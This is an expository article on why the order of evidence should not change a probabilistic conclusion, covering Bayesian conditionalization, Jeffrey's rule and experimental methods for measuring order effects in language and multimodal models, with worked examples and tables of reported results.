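# Evidence-order effects and path dependence in language models' in-context judgements

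## Why the order of evidence should not change a conclusion

An order effect is a change in a final judgement caused only by rearranging the evidence. Psychologists have long found such effects in people, and language models show them too. For example, a model given five findings about a disputed claim may estimate a different probability for the claim if the findings are shuffled. Under probability theory, that difference is a mistake unless the new order changes what the text conveys, as some rearrangements do.

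### What the model reads and how it answers

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The text it receives is its context: the instructions, any documents that a user has pasted in or a search tool has fetched, the question and, in a conversation, everything both sides have written so far. Its only other source of information is the general knowledge that training left in its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes.

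There are two common ways to measure a model's credence, the probability it gives to a claim. One is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 100 and take the number it writes. The other is to ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities of the two answer tokens. If the model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.15 on "No" and the rest on other tokens, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The two methods can give different results, so a comparison between evidence orders has to use the same one throughout.

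A model of this kind is stateless, meaning that its weights stay fixed during use and it keeps nothing from one query to the next. When a user adds a second document to a conversation, the software sends the whole conversation again and the model computes its answer from all of it. Serving software usually stores intermediate results for the unchanged part of the string, which saves time without changing the calculation. It is therefore a little imprecise to say that the model "updates", because the same function maps every string to probabilities. The credence "after A" is the function's value on a string that contains A, and the credence "after A and B" is its value on a longer string that contains both. A person who hears B an hour after A may have forgotten half of A, but the model still has every word of A in its context when B arrives, so forgetting, at least in the ordinary sense,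 can't explain an order effect here.

### Conditionalization

The Bayesian rule for learning, called conditionalization, is to set the new credence in a claim H equal to the old credence in H given E after learning E and nothing else.

P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Now let two pieces of evidence arrive, A first. Write P_A for the credences after A. Conditionalizing those on B gives

P_A(H | B) = P_A(H and B) / P_A(B) = [P(H and A and B) / P(A)] / [P(A and B) / P(A)]

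P(A) cancels, leaving P(H and A and B) / P(A and B), which is P(H | A and B). If B had come first, P(B) would have cancelled and left the same expression, because "A and B" and "B and A" are the same proposition. The only condition is that the prior probability of A and B together is greater than zero.

Philosophers call this property commutativity. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, treats it as a general principle that applies outside the Bayesian formalism too: the order in which someone acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable to believe on that evidence. The computer scientist Bart Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, describes the result as folklore that authors seldom write down. He attributes this to the usual notation, P(H | E), which makes successive updates awkward to express because it omits the distribution being updated.

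Jacobs illustrates this with a survey of birds. The prior credences that a bird is a robin, crow, sparrow or woodpecker are 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6. A first count finds 200 robins, 150 crows, 50 sparrows and 100 woodpeckers. Jacobs multiplies each prior by its count and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 12/31, 12/31, 3/31 and 4/31. A year later a second count finds 100, 150, 100 and 50, and the same operation gives 12/35, 18/35, 3/35 and 2/35. Taking the second count first gives different intermediate credences (3/13, 6/13, 3/13 and 1/13) but the same final ones. Raw counts are rather crude weights, and a statistician would model the survey differently, but the lesson still holds because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product.

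The multiplication is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. For two pieces of evidence:

odds(H | A and B) = odds(H) × P(A | H) / P(A | not-H) × P(B | H and A) / P(B | not-H and A)

Each fraction after the prior odds is a likelihood ratio, also called a Bayes factor. It compares how probable the evidence is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of each ratio is the weight of that piece of evidence, the amount by which it changes the log-odds. Weight is sometimes measured in decibans, calculated as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor.

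In this example, H is the claim that someone deliberately set a warehouse fire, and its prior odds are even. Evidence A is a trace of petrol on the floor, which is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Evidence B is an alarm log with no entry that night, which is one third as likely if H is true as if it is false. We assume for now that once we know whether H is true, neither finding changes the probability of the other.

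| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1:1, credence 0.50 | 1:1, credence 0.50 |
| After one piece | 4:1, credence 0.80 | 1:3, credence 0.25 |
| After both | 4:3, credence 0.571 | 4:3, credence 0.571 |

A weighs +6.02 decibans and B weighs −4.77, so they total +1.25 in either order. Halfway through, the two readers' probabilities differ by 0.55 because each has seen a different piece of evidence. There would be an order effect only if they still differed in the last row, after both had seen A and B.

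The order makes no difference even when the pieces of evidence are dependent, provided that the second likelihood takes the first piece as given, as the formula above does. Suppose the two findings in the example are connected. Petrol turns up in 80% of deliberate fires and 20% of others, an empty log in 40% and 60%, and both together in 20% and 15%. A reader who meets the petrol first multiplies the odds by 4 and then, for the log given the petrol, by 1/3. A reader who meets the log first multiplies by 2/3 and then, for the petrol given the log, by 2. After one finding, the first reader puts the probability of a deliberate fire at 0.80 and the second at 0.40, but both finish at odds of 4:3.

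So an ideal Bayesian can give the same finding a likelihood ratio of 4 when it comes early and 2 when it comes late. An experimenter who recorded only the change in belief after each piece of evidence might wrongly diagnose a bias towards early evidence.

A reasoner can also be order-invariant and badly wrong. Suppose a second newspaper copies the first one's report of the petrol. Given the first report, the copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A reader who counts it at 4 again reaches odds of 16:1, a credence of 0.94, whichever report comes first. A model that answers 0.5 to every question is order-invariant too. Order-invariance is one of several requirements on a Bayesian reasoner. Another is the martingale property, that a credence must equal its own expected future value. A reasoner who breaks such requirements may accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens.

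### Exchangeable observations

Conditionalization alone guarantees that shuffling evidence leaves the conclusion unchanged only when the shuffled evidence still reports the same events. Suppose the evidence reads "toss 1 came up heads" and "toss 2 came up tails". Swapping the two sentences does not change what they report about the tosses, so the derivation above applies. But if the evidence reads just "heads, tails", and the reader identifies each toss by its position, then "tails, heads" reports a different event. Whether the two events should lead to the same conclusion depends on what one believed about the process beforehand.

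Observations are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in every order. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. The probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of heads, tails, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has the same probability. The tosses are exchangeable even though they are not independent, since each head makes the next one more likely. The credence that the fourth toss will be heads depends only on how many heads and tails came before, so it is 3/5 after any of the three sequences.

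The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved why exchangeability has this effect. If someone regards an endless series of yes-or-no observations as exchangeable, their credences exactly match those of a person who thinks the series has a fixed but unknown chance of "yes", spreads credence over the possible values of that chance, and treats the observations as independent once the chance is known. For a finite series the match is generally approximate, and it gets closer the longer the series that the finite one could be part of. The theorem needs only a symmetry in the credences to derive the familiar picture of learning an unknown rate, and Costa, in *From exchangeability to rational belief*, reads it as a principle of rational inference under uncertainty. Jacobs recommends storing such data as a multiset, which records how often each item occurs but not the order.

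Many series are not exchangeable. A pupil who gets two sums wrong and then two right has probably learned something, while one who gets two right and then two wrong may be tiring. Both have two right answers out of four, but the sensible forecasts for their fifth sum differ. A model given those answers as a bare list should therefore respond to their order.

### When order carries information

Order most often matters when it implies a chronology that the text doesn't state. Jacobs gives the pair "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order, Bob seems kind. In the reverse order he seems less so, perhaps because his visit now looks like the cause of the illness. Jacobs presents this as a mismatch between human minds, which are sensitive to order, and Bayesian updating, which is not. He reports that such effects have led some psychologists to model judgement with quantum probability,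 where "and" does not commute. He adds that AI tools meant to behave like humans should also update non-commutatively.

The example is weaker than that use of it suggests. Speakers mostly describe events in the order they happened, so a listener who hears about the visit first has some reason to think it happened first. The order of the two sentences is part of the listener's evidence, and a strict Bayesian who conditionalizes on all of that evidence will also think differently of Bob in the two cases.

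In *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026), Wu, Kuai and colleagues make a stronger claim for order. They criticise systems that fetch facts for a language model and supply them as an unordered set. Their test case is port disruption during tropical storms, in which a storm intensifies, a gale warning follows, the port suspends vessel operations and closes, and cargo waits until it reopens. Their benchmark contains 2,917 real scenarios from 145 American ports, with descriptions at successive forecast horizons. They report that retrieving facts as ordered chains works better than retrieving them as sets. They also state as a formal proposition that, for some pairs of facts and some questions, the probability of an answer depends on the order of the facts.

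The order of events surely matters, since a closure before a warning means something different from a closure after one. But if each fact carries its time, as the facts in their system do, the order of the sentences need not matter, because a shuffled list holds the same information as a sorted one and an ideal reader could re-sort it. Models may do better with sorted chains only because they are bad at re-sorting.

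Order also carries information when it was chosen for a reason. An advocate may open with the strongest point, and a search engine lists results in order of estimated relevance. A witness who talks about the weather for ten minutes before mentioning the petrol may be reluctant to mention it. Sometimes the instructions define what position means, for example that later entries replace earlier ones, or that the first document is the official policy and the rest are comments on it.

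All these cases fit into one more factor in the odds. Let O be the fact that the text puts A before B.

odds(H | A, B and O) = odds(H | A and B) × P(O | H, A and B) / P(O | not-H, A and B)

If the arrangement is as likely when H is true as when it is false, the last ratio is 1 and the order should have no effect. Such an arrangement is a task-preserving order, meaning that it leaves the information relevant to the question unchanged. A language model conditions on a string, such as "A then B", and a coherent set of probabilities over strings may treat "B then A" differently, so sensitivity to order is an error only when the orders being compared are task-preserving.

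An experimenter who picks the order by tossing a coin knows that the last ratio is 1, but the model has only the text, and the order was not random in most of its training text. Before counting an order effect as an error, the experimenter should either tell the model that the order is arbitrary or use evidence for which no sensible reader would suppose otherwise.

### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalization takes the evidence as certain once learned, and often it isn't. Blurred camera footage may make it likelier that a van stood outside the warehouse without settling the matter. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Let E be the claim about the van. One first decides on a new credence in E and then passes the change on to everything else:

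P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E)

The rule leaves the two conditional credences unchanged, a requirement called rigidity. If the new credence in E is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Jeffrey's rule does not generally commute. Suppose P(H | E) is 0.9 and P(H | not-E) is 0.2, and one input shifts P(E) to 0.8 while another shifts it to 0.3. Applied in that order, the inputs leave P(E) at 0.3 and P(H) at 0.41. In the reverse order, they leave P(E) at 0.8 and P(H) at 0.76, because the last input overrides the earlier one. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) uses this kind of conflict between two inputs about one variable to warn users of the rule, and suggests mixing the inputs and applying them jointly.

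The order of two shifts in probability can matter even when they don't contradict each other outright. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, the mathematician Carl Wagner works through an example of Jeffrey's with four possible states of probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Claim E covers the first and second states, and claim F covers the first and fourth. Shifting E to 0.5 lowers F from 0.5 to about 0.452, and shifting F back to 0.5 then lowers E to about 0.489. In the reverse order, the first shift does nothing because F is already at 0.5, and the second leaves E at 0.5 and F at about 0.452. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell (1982) proved that the two orders agree if and only if shifting either claim first leaves the other's probability unchanged.

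This mostly shows that "shift E to 0.8" is a poor description of a piece of evidence, not that Jeffrey's rule or the demand for commutativity is wrong. As Wagner recounts, Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in letters of the late 1950s that the new credence reflects all the old evidence as well as the new. For example, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a Bayes factor of 4, while moving from 0.3 to 0.8 takes a factor of about 9.3. The input with the same label in both orders was therefore weak evidence in one order and much stronger evidence in the other, so the two orders did not contain the same two pieces of evidence.

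Hartry Field (1978) rewrote the rule so that its inputs describe only the new evidence. His parameters are geometric means of Bayes factors (for a plain E or not-E, the square root of the factor and its inverse). If the probability of E again starts at 0.5, applying the factors 4 and then 3/28 moves it to 0.8 and then to 0.3. Reversing the order moves it to about 0.097 and then to 0.3. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argued more generally that identical learning means identical Bayes factors. He proved that identical factors are sufficient for the two orders to agree and, under mild conditions, necessary.

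Jeffrey tried a simpler measure than the odds ratio, the ratio of the new probability to the old one. But this ratio limits what the prior could have been. For example, a credence of 0.6 cannot double, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In Jeffrey's own example, the intermediate "probabilities" added up to 441/437, which is more than 1. This is a good reason to measure the weight of evidence in log-odds rather than percentage points.

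Daniel Garber (1980) objected to Field's version, which took the parameters to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. On that reading, if one look at the footage multiplies the odds by 4, five looks at the same footage should multiply them by 1,024, which is absurd. Wagner answers that one can keep the mathematics by letting each factor stand for what someone learns instead of for a stimulus. A second look at the same frames, like the copied newspaper report, teaches little or nothing, so its factor is close to 1.

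Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defended the original rule differently. As Cassell (2019) summarises him in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, reversing the order of the inputs does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. An experience that raises someone's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 is different from one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. So when changing the order of the inputs changes the result, the two sequences do not contain the same experiences. Cassell objects that, although this defence saves the rule, its inputs no longer play the role that evidence plays in ordinary conditionalization.

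Jonathan Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, raises a harder problem, which concerns evidence that later loses its support. Suppose the footage raises the credence in the van from 0.5 to 0.8, but then turns out to show the wrong night. The credence should fall back to 0.5. Before anyone watched the footage, though, a mistake about its date had no bearing on whether a van was there. Rigidity preserves that irrelevance, so learning about the mistake leaves the credence at 0.8. Someone who learned about it first would have stayed at 0.5. Wagner (2011) replies in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that Weisberg applied the rule to a set of possibilities for which rigidity clearly fails, and that the problem disappears on a suitable set. Huber (2014) calls the paradox a false alarm for anyone who conditionalizes properly. Gallow accepts the difficulty and offers a new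 rule for evidence whose force depends on background theory, which reduces to conditionalization when there is no such dependence.

For a language model Wagner's reply seems to me the wrong place to stop and the right place to start.

The model receives the footage as a sentence, "the camera appears to show a van". That sentence is certainly in the context, so the model should conditionalize on the fact that the report contains it. The likelihood of that fact depends jointly on whether there was a van and whether the date is right, and conditionalizing on it and on the news about the date gives the same result in either order. Uncertainty about what a report proves therefore does not justify an order effect.

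The exception is a context that supplies bare probabilities. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, compares Jeffrey's rule with Pearl's, which multiplies credences by graded likelihoods and, unlike Jeffrey's, gives the same result in any order. He suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits correction and Pearl's suits improvement, and in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) he finds that the two rules differ in the same way when data come in batches. The distinction also applies to prompts. "Use 0.8 for the van", followed by "use 0.3 for the van", is a correction, so the later line should replace the earlier one. "A test four times as likely if there was a van" is further evidence, and its place in the text should not matter.

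In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) study how to respond to another person's probability. Someone at 0.4 who reads a columnist at 0.8 might split the difference and move to 0.6. Splitting again with a second columnist at 0.2 gives 0.4, but reading the two columnists in the opposite order gives 0.55. A model that averages each new opinion into its running estimate will likewise give the most weight to the last one. Pettigrew and Weisberg favour multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, because the order then doesn't affect the result. This method takes the reader from 0.4 to about 0.73 after the first columnist and back to 0.4 after the second, and the reverse order also ends at 0.4. Its drawback is that it counts shared evidence twice when both columnists rely on the same source.

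## How to measure an order effect while the evidence stays fixed

An experiment on order has to compare prompts that present the same evidence in different orders and differ in nothing else that could change the answer. This is hard because moving a paragraph also moves any instructions inside it, the letters labelling the answer options can bias the answer, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Researchers mostly swap two sources that disagree, move one informative item to different positions among uninformative ones, or shuffle all the items several times.

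### Swapping two sources that disagree

The paired swap needs two sources that support different answers, such as a lab report of petrol on the warehouse floor and an inspector's note that there was none. One prompt contains the instruction, lab report, note and question, in that order, and the other swaps the report and the note. The wording, the positions of the instruction and question, and the model's settings stay the same. If the instruction tells the model which source to answer from, both orders are task-preserving.

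The change in selection rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the lab's answer when the lab report comes last, minus the same share when it comes first. The log-odds swap score uses the probabilities of the answer tokens instead:

s = ln [P(lab's answer) / P(note's answer)]

swap score = s(lab last) − s(lab first)

Here are four invented questions of this kind, with the probability that the model gives to the lab's answer.

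| Question | Lab first | Lab last | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The model picks the lab's answer on two questions out of four when the lab report comes first and on three when it comes last, so the selection rate rises by 25 percentage points. The mean swap score is 0.97, or 4.2 decibans, so putting the lab report last typically multiplies the odds of the lab's answer by about 2.6. All four questions show an effect, but the probability of the lab's answer crosses 0.5 only on question 2, so the model changes its answer only there.

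A result of zero is therefore weak evidence that order makes no difference. The selection rate does not change if no probability crosses 0.5, or if as many answers move towards the lab as away from it. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the mean swap score, so the spread of the individual scores is worth reporting too. Some questions are also too easy to reveal an order effect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that tested every order of the answer options on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%. Above that range, a ceiling effect hid it.

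### Images and recordings against text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, applied the paired swap to multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text. They tested three vision models on 240 images each from the GQA and VQAv2 collections, and three speech models on 240 recordings each from Fluent Speech Commands and SLURP. They wrote a description of each image that got the detail in question wrong, such as the colour of a cup, but left the rest of the scene unchanged wherever possible. They supplied text for each recording that conflicted with the spoken command.

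The instruction before both sources told the model to answer from the attachment, so the correct answer was the same in both orders. The question and its two options came last. Given only the attachment, the models answered correctly 88.3 to 99.4% of the time. The table shows how often they still gave the attachment's answer when the text contradicted it, and how much swapping the sources changed that rate when the text was unrelated.

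| Dataset | Model | Attachment first (%) | Attachment last (%) | Change (points) | Mean swap score | Change with unrelated text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 28.3 | 45.0 | +16.7 | 0.65 | +1.5 |
| GQA | Idefics3 | 41.0 | 67.7 | +26.7 | 3.83 | −2.1 |
| GQA | Pixtral | 23.5 | 35.6 | +12.1 | 1.38 | +2.7 |
| VQAv2 | Qwen2.5-VL | 70.0 | 85.0 | +15.0 | 1.07 | +0.2 |
| VQAv2 | Idefics3 | 66.9 | 95.0 | +28.1 | 4.77 | 0.0 |
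| VQAv2 | Pixtral | 61.7 | 75.8 | +14.2 | 1.87 | 0.0 |
| Fluent | Qwen2-Audio | 20.2 | 47.7 | +27.5 | 3.57 | +5.8 |
| Fluent | Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.7 | 53.8 | +11.0 | 0.42 | +0.6 |
| Fluent | Phi-4 Multimodal | 27.3 | 53.3 | +26.0 | 1.59 | +2.1 |
| SLURP | Qwen2-Audio | 6.0 | 31.3 | +25.2 | 2.44 | +3.5 |
| SLURP | Qwen2.5-Omni | 19.4 | 29.2 | +9.8 | 0.66 | −1.7 |
| SLURP | Phi-4 Multimodal | 15.0 | 29.2 | +14.2 | 1.74 | +2.3 |

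Putting the attachment last raised the selection rate in all twelve combinations, by 9.8 to 28.1 points, and every swap score was positive with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The two statistics rank the effects differently, though. Selection rates changed by almost the same amount for Idefics3 on GQA and Phi-4 on Fluent Speech Commands, but the odds changed by a factor of about 46 for Idefics3 and about 5 for Phi-4. Idefics3 presumably gives more extreme probabilities, so changing its answers takes a larger shift in the odds.

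To check whether an attachment does better at the end whatever the text contains, Li and colleagues repeated the swaps with text that agreed with the attachment and with unrelated text. With matching text, the swap changed the rate by between −2.3 and +0.8 points, except for Idefics3 on GQA, where putting the image last lowered it by 6.3 points. That model answered 98.5% of the questions correctly from the description alone and 89.6% from the image alone, so the drop may have come from a shift towards the later source, which it read less well. With unrelated text, the changes ranged from −2.1 to +5.8 points. Subtracting these from the changes seen when the text and attachment conflicted leaves 9.4 to 28.8 points.

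The subtraction is less conclusive than it looks because the selection rates with unrelated text had little room to rise. The models already chose the attachment's answer 81.7 to 98.8% of the time when the attachment came first. The controls show that order changes far more answers when the sources conflict, but because they compare selection rates, they can't rule out an effect on the log-odds when the sources don't conflict.

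Some other explanations had less support. When the team told the vision models to prioritise the image in a conflict, the effect was still 89 to 145% of its original size. When they removed the image and swapped the order of a correct description and a false one, the effects ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, so a general preference for later text may contribute but can't explain the whole result. Inserting 64 or 256 filler tokens between image and text enlarged the effect in five combinations and shrank it in the sixth. Qwen2-Audio showed an effect of 33.3 points on Fluent Speech Commands even when it answered freely instead of picking a letter.

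### When the instructions move with the evidence

In an earlier paper, *Words or Vision*, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite for Phi-3.5, which relied more on the text when the image came last. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran that paper's protocol on Qwen2.5-VL. On 1,000 VQAv2 questions, putting the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image from 42.6% to 28.9%.

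The explanation is that the image in that protocol swaps places with a block of text containing the false description, the task instructions, and a warning that the text may be irrelevant or inaccurate. Moving the image from first to last therefore also moves the instructions from the middle of the prompt to the start. The measured effect combines both changes, and the design cannot separate them.

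One test removed the warning, fixed the instruction at the front, and fixed the question and options at the end. On 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone, moving the image after the other source then raised image-supported answers from 14.9% to 32.6%. But that comparison changed several things at once. A cleaner test kept the original instructions and warning and only fixed their position, before both sources. The effect of moving the image last was −28.6 points under the original layout and +9.5 points with the instructions fixed, a difference of 38.1 points.

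The direction of that reversal is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper is unclear about how many examples the test used. The text describes the test as using "the same examples" just after introducing the 807, but the figure caption labels it exploratory and gives 20 examples. The three percentages match 6, 2 and 8 out of 21, which suggests the smaller sample.

Testing only one layout can be misleading even when the instructions stay in the same place. MCR-BENCH, a benchmark of conflicts between audio and text, always puts the audio first. In its vocal sound classification task, accuracy under misleading text rose from 12.7% to 64.0% when the audio was moved from first to last, on 1,000 examples and with the benchmark's own warning in place. Someone who saw only the audio-first result would conclude that the model mostly ignores the audio.

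Source labels and answer wording can also interfere with measuring an order effect. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two notes that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and presented one note as more recent. Simply swapping the notes would not have separated the model's preference for one word from its response to the label. Fitch therefore ran four versions of each item, crossing which note came first with which word the recent note recommended, and measured the log-odds of one fixed word, such as "Waterfall", in each. The average of the four is the preference for that word. The effect of position is the average when "Waterfall" comes second minus the average when it comes first. The effect of the label is the average when the recent note recommends "Waterfall" minus the average when the older note does.

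In pilot runs without this crossing, word preference alone produced a swing of 1.58 in log-odds, which an experimenter who used a single order could have mistaken for an effect of position. The full design used 13 pairs of words and ten prompt templates. The model favoured the first note in all ten templates, but the strength of the preference varied fivefold with the wording. A result from one template therefore can't show how strongly position affects a model's judgements in general.

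### One informative item among neutral ones

A swap moves two sources at once, so a positive score could mean that the later source gained influence or that the earlier one lost it. A swap also compares only two positions. Both problems go away if only one item is relevant to the judgement.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built lists of ten experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis, nine neutral and one strongly supportive. They put the supportive result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the neutral results in the same relative order, and asked the model each time for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They measured the order effect as the log-odds when the supportive result came first minus the mean log-odds for the three later positions. It ranged from −0.27 to +1.01 decibans across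 seven models.

If the order made no difference, the four probabilities would be equal. A single contrast can be zero even when they differ. For example, if the log-odds at the four positions are 6, 4, 4 and 6 decibans, the first minus the last is zero, while the first minus the mean of the others is 1.3. Igoe and colleagues avoided the first-minus-last contrast because one of their models had this shape, with the last position as elevated as the first. Their own statistic, the first minus the mean of the others, could also be zero if a rise at one later position offset a fall at another, so it is safer to examine all four values than to rely on any summary of them.

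The padding also has to be neutral in practice. Moving the key item from position 1 to position 10 shifts each of the other nine up by one place, so if any of them affect the model's judgement, the curve includes their order effects as well.

The same design works with accuracy in place of a stated probability. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the one document that answered a question at five different positions in a set of 20. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, which in English ranged from 2.1 to 6.8 points across eight models. Such gaps understate how often order matters for individual questions. If a model answers one question correctly only when the document comes first, and another only when it comes last, both answers depend on order, but the two positions have the same average accuracy.

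### Shuffling everything several times

A permutation audit measures how often individual answers change when the evidence is reordered. The experimenter takes the complete set of evidence, draws several random orders, asks the same question under each and checks whether all the answers agree. The flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one answer differs. The experimenter doesn't need to know which items matter, so the method suits realistic material, but it doesn't show which positions have the most influence on the model's answers.

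*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) is the largest audit of multimodal models so far. It tested 18 models on 12 datasets in May 2026, with more than 400,000 trials. It reordered five kinds of material, drew six orders for each question and used them for every model. These are the flip rates in percent for all 18 models and for the best model of each of three companies.

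| Material reordered | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Evidence passages | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Sets of images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Mixed text and images | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |

More capable models flipped less often. Gemini-Pro had the lowest average flip rate over the five kinds, 13.4%, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, had the highest, 62%. The row for mixed material is the least certain because many of its answers are whole paragraphs, and another language model judged whether they were equivalent. In a check on questions with short known answers, the judge's flip rates were 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher than those from direct scoring.

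Some questions in the original data referred to images by position, so shuffling the images would have changed the task. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded these questions, which made up 52 of the 70 in one image dataset and 5 of the 200 in another.

A flip rate depends heavily on the number of orders tested. Suppose a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.95 under each order, independently, and otherwise gives one particular alternative. With two orders, the answers differ on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of questions. With six orders, at least two of the answers differ on 1 − 0.95⁶ − 0.05⁶, or about 26%, of questions, even though the model is the same. A flip rate of zero shows only that no answer changed across the orders tested, and six passages have 720 possible orders.

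Verdicts can also change when the probabilities behind them barely differ. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the clinical evidence in medical cases up to a fixed point, kept everything after it the same, and found that 29.0 to 52.9% of final diagnoses changed. In the runs that reached that point, all models but one gave the candidate diagnoses very similar probabilities there in both orders, yet 6.2 to 20.6% of their final diagnoses differed. Some of these differences may have arisen because the top diagnoses were nearly tied, and some may have been unrelated to order.

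### Noise between identical runs

In the calculation above, the 5% of unusual answers could be pure chance. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, but small numerical differences between runs can still change the output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from gpt-4o-mini and 9% from llama3.1-8b. Many of those outputs may have differed only in wording, but researchers running an order experiment still need to measure how often the answer itself changes when the prompt stays the same.

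An experiment can control for flips that occur without reordering by repeating one order as many times as it uses different orders. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the original order six times at temperature 0 and calculated the flip rate among these identical prompts. Subtracting this rate from the flip rate across six different orders estimates how much instability reordering adds.

| Material and model | Same order six times (%) | Six different orders (%) | Excess (points) |
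|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Medical images, Gemini-Flash 3 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Medical passages, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Medical passages, Gemini-Flash 3 | 15 | 21 | 6 |

In every row, changing the order produces more flips than repeating the same prompt, but in three of the four rows, repetition alone produces more than half as many flips as reordering. When the answer options in a general knowledge test were reordered, the excess over repetition made up a larger share of the flips, about 51 to 75%. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, noise obscured the difference. Subtracting the flips found under repetition gives an estimate of the order effect for the whole set, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular flip came from noise or order.

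This control covers only the two Gemini models, so the headline flip rates for the other 16 include an unknown amount of noise. This uncertainty matters most for the Claude and ChatGPT models, because their interfaces don't let users set the temperature in this mode. A separate check ran each order three times, and the repeats disagreed in about 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. But taking the majority answer of the three repeats changed the flip rates across orders by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the six commercial models, which suggests that noise doesn't account for most of the flips.

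Repeats give a baseline for other statistics too. *PRISM* (2026) studied a model that scores several candidate texts in one prompt, and measured how its scores responded to small changes in length and formality. These responses had a correlation of 0.68 between repeats of the same order but only 0.32 between different orders. Because the correlation between repeats is also below 1, the change of order doesn't explain the entire shortfall from 1 between different orders.

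The swap score also needs repeated runs, even though it uses token probabilities rather than randomly sampled tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably between identical runs, while those near 0 and 1 varied negligibly. But a negligible change in probability can still be a sizeable change in log-odds. A change from 0.990 to 0.991 shifts the log-odds by 0.11, compared with 0.04 for a change from 0.50 to 0.51.

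### Evidence order and option order

Shuffling answer options is a different experiment from shuffling evidence, because the options are candidate conclusions and carry no information about which one is true. Models also often favour a particular letter regardless of the answer it labels. The same model can be much more sensitive to one kind of shuffling than the other. In the study that hid a document among 20, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points between document positions in English. On a separate multiple-choice test with five worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy varied by 56.9 points depending on the letter of the correct answer.

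Letter preference can contaminate a study of evidence order if the letters change along with the evidence. In the warehouse example, suppose the lab's answer has log-odds of −0.3 when the lab report comes first and +0.3 when it comes last, so the true swap score is 0.6. The model also adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer carries the letter A. An experimenter who lists the options in the order in which the sources mention them will label the lab's answer A in the first prompt and B in the second. The measured log-odds are then 0.2 and −0.2, and the lab report seems to lose influence by coming last. Counterbalancing means running both letterings under both orders:

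| | Lab's answer is A | Lab's answer is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab report first | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Lab report last | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Each row adds the letter preference once and subtracts it once, so the preference cancels in the averages and leaves the correct score of 0.6. This is why the vision and speech experiments ran every prompt under both letterings.

Selection rates can miss an order effect that shows up in the log-odds. If the preference for A were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the model would pick A in all four cells. It would then pick the lab's answer half the time in either order, so the selection rate would not change despite a real order effect. Counterbalancing removes the bias towards a letter, but it doesn't stop a strong preference from hiding the effect of the evidence in the selection rates.

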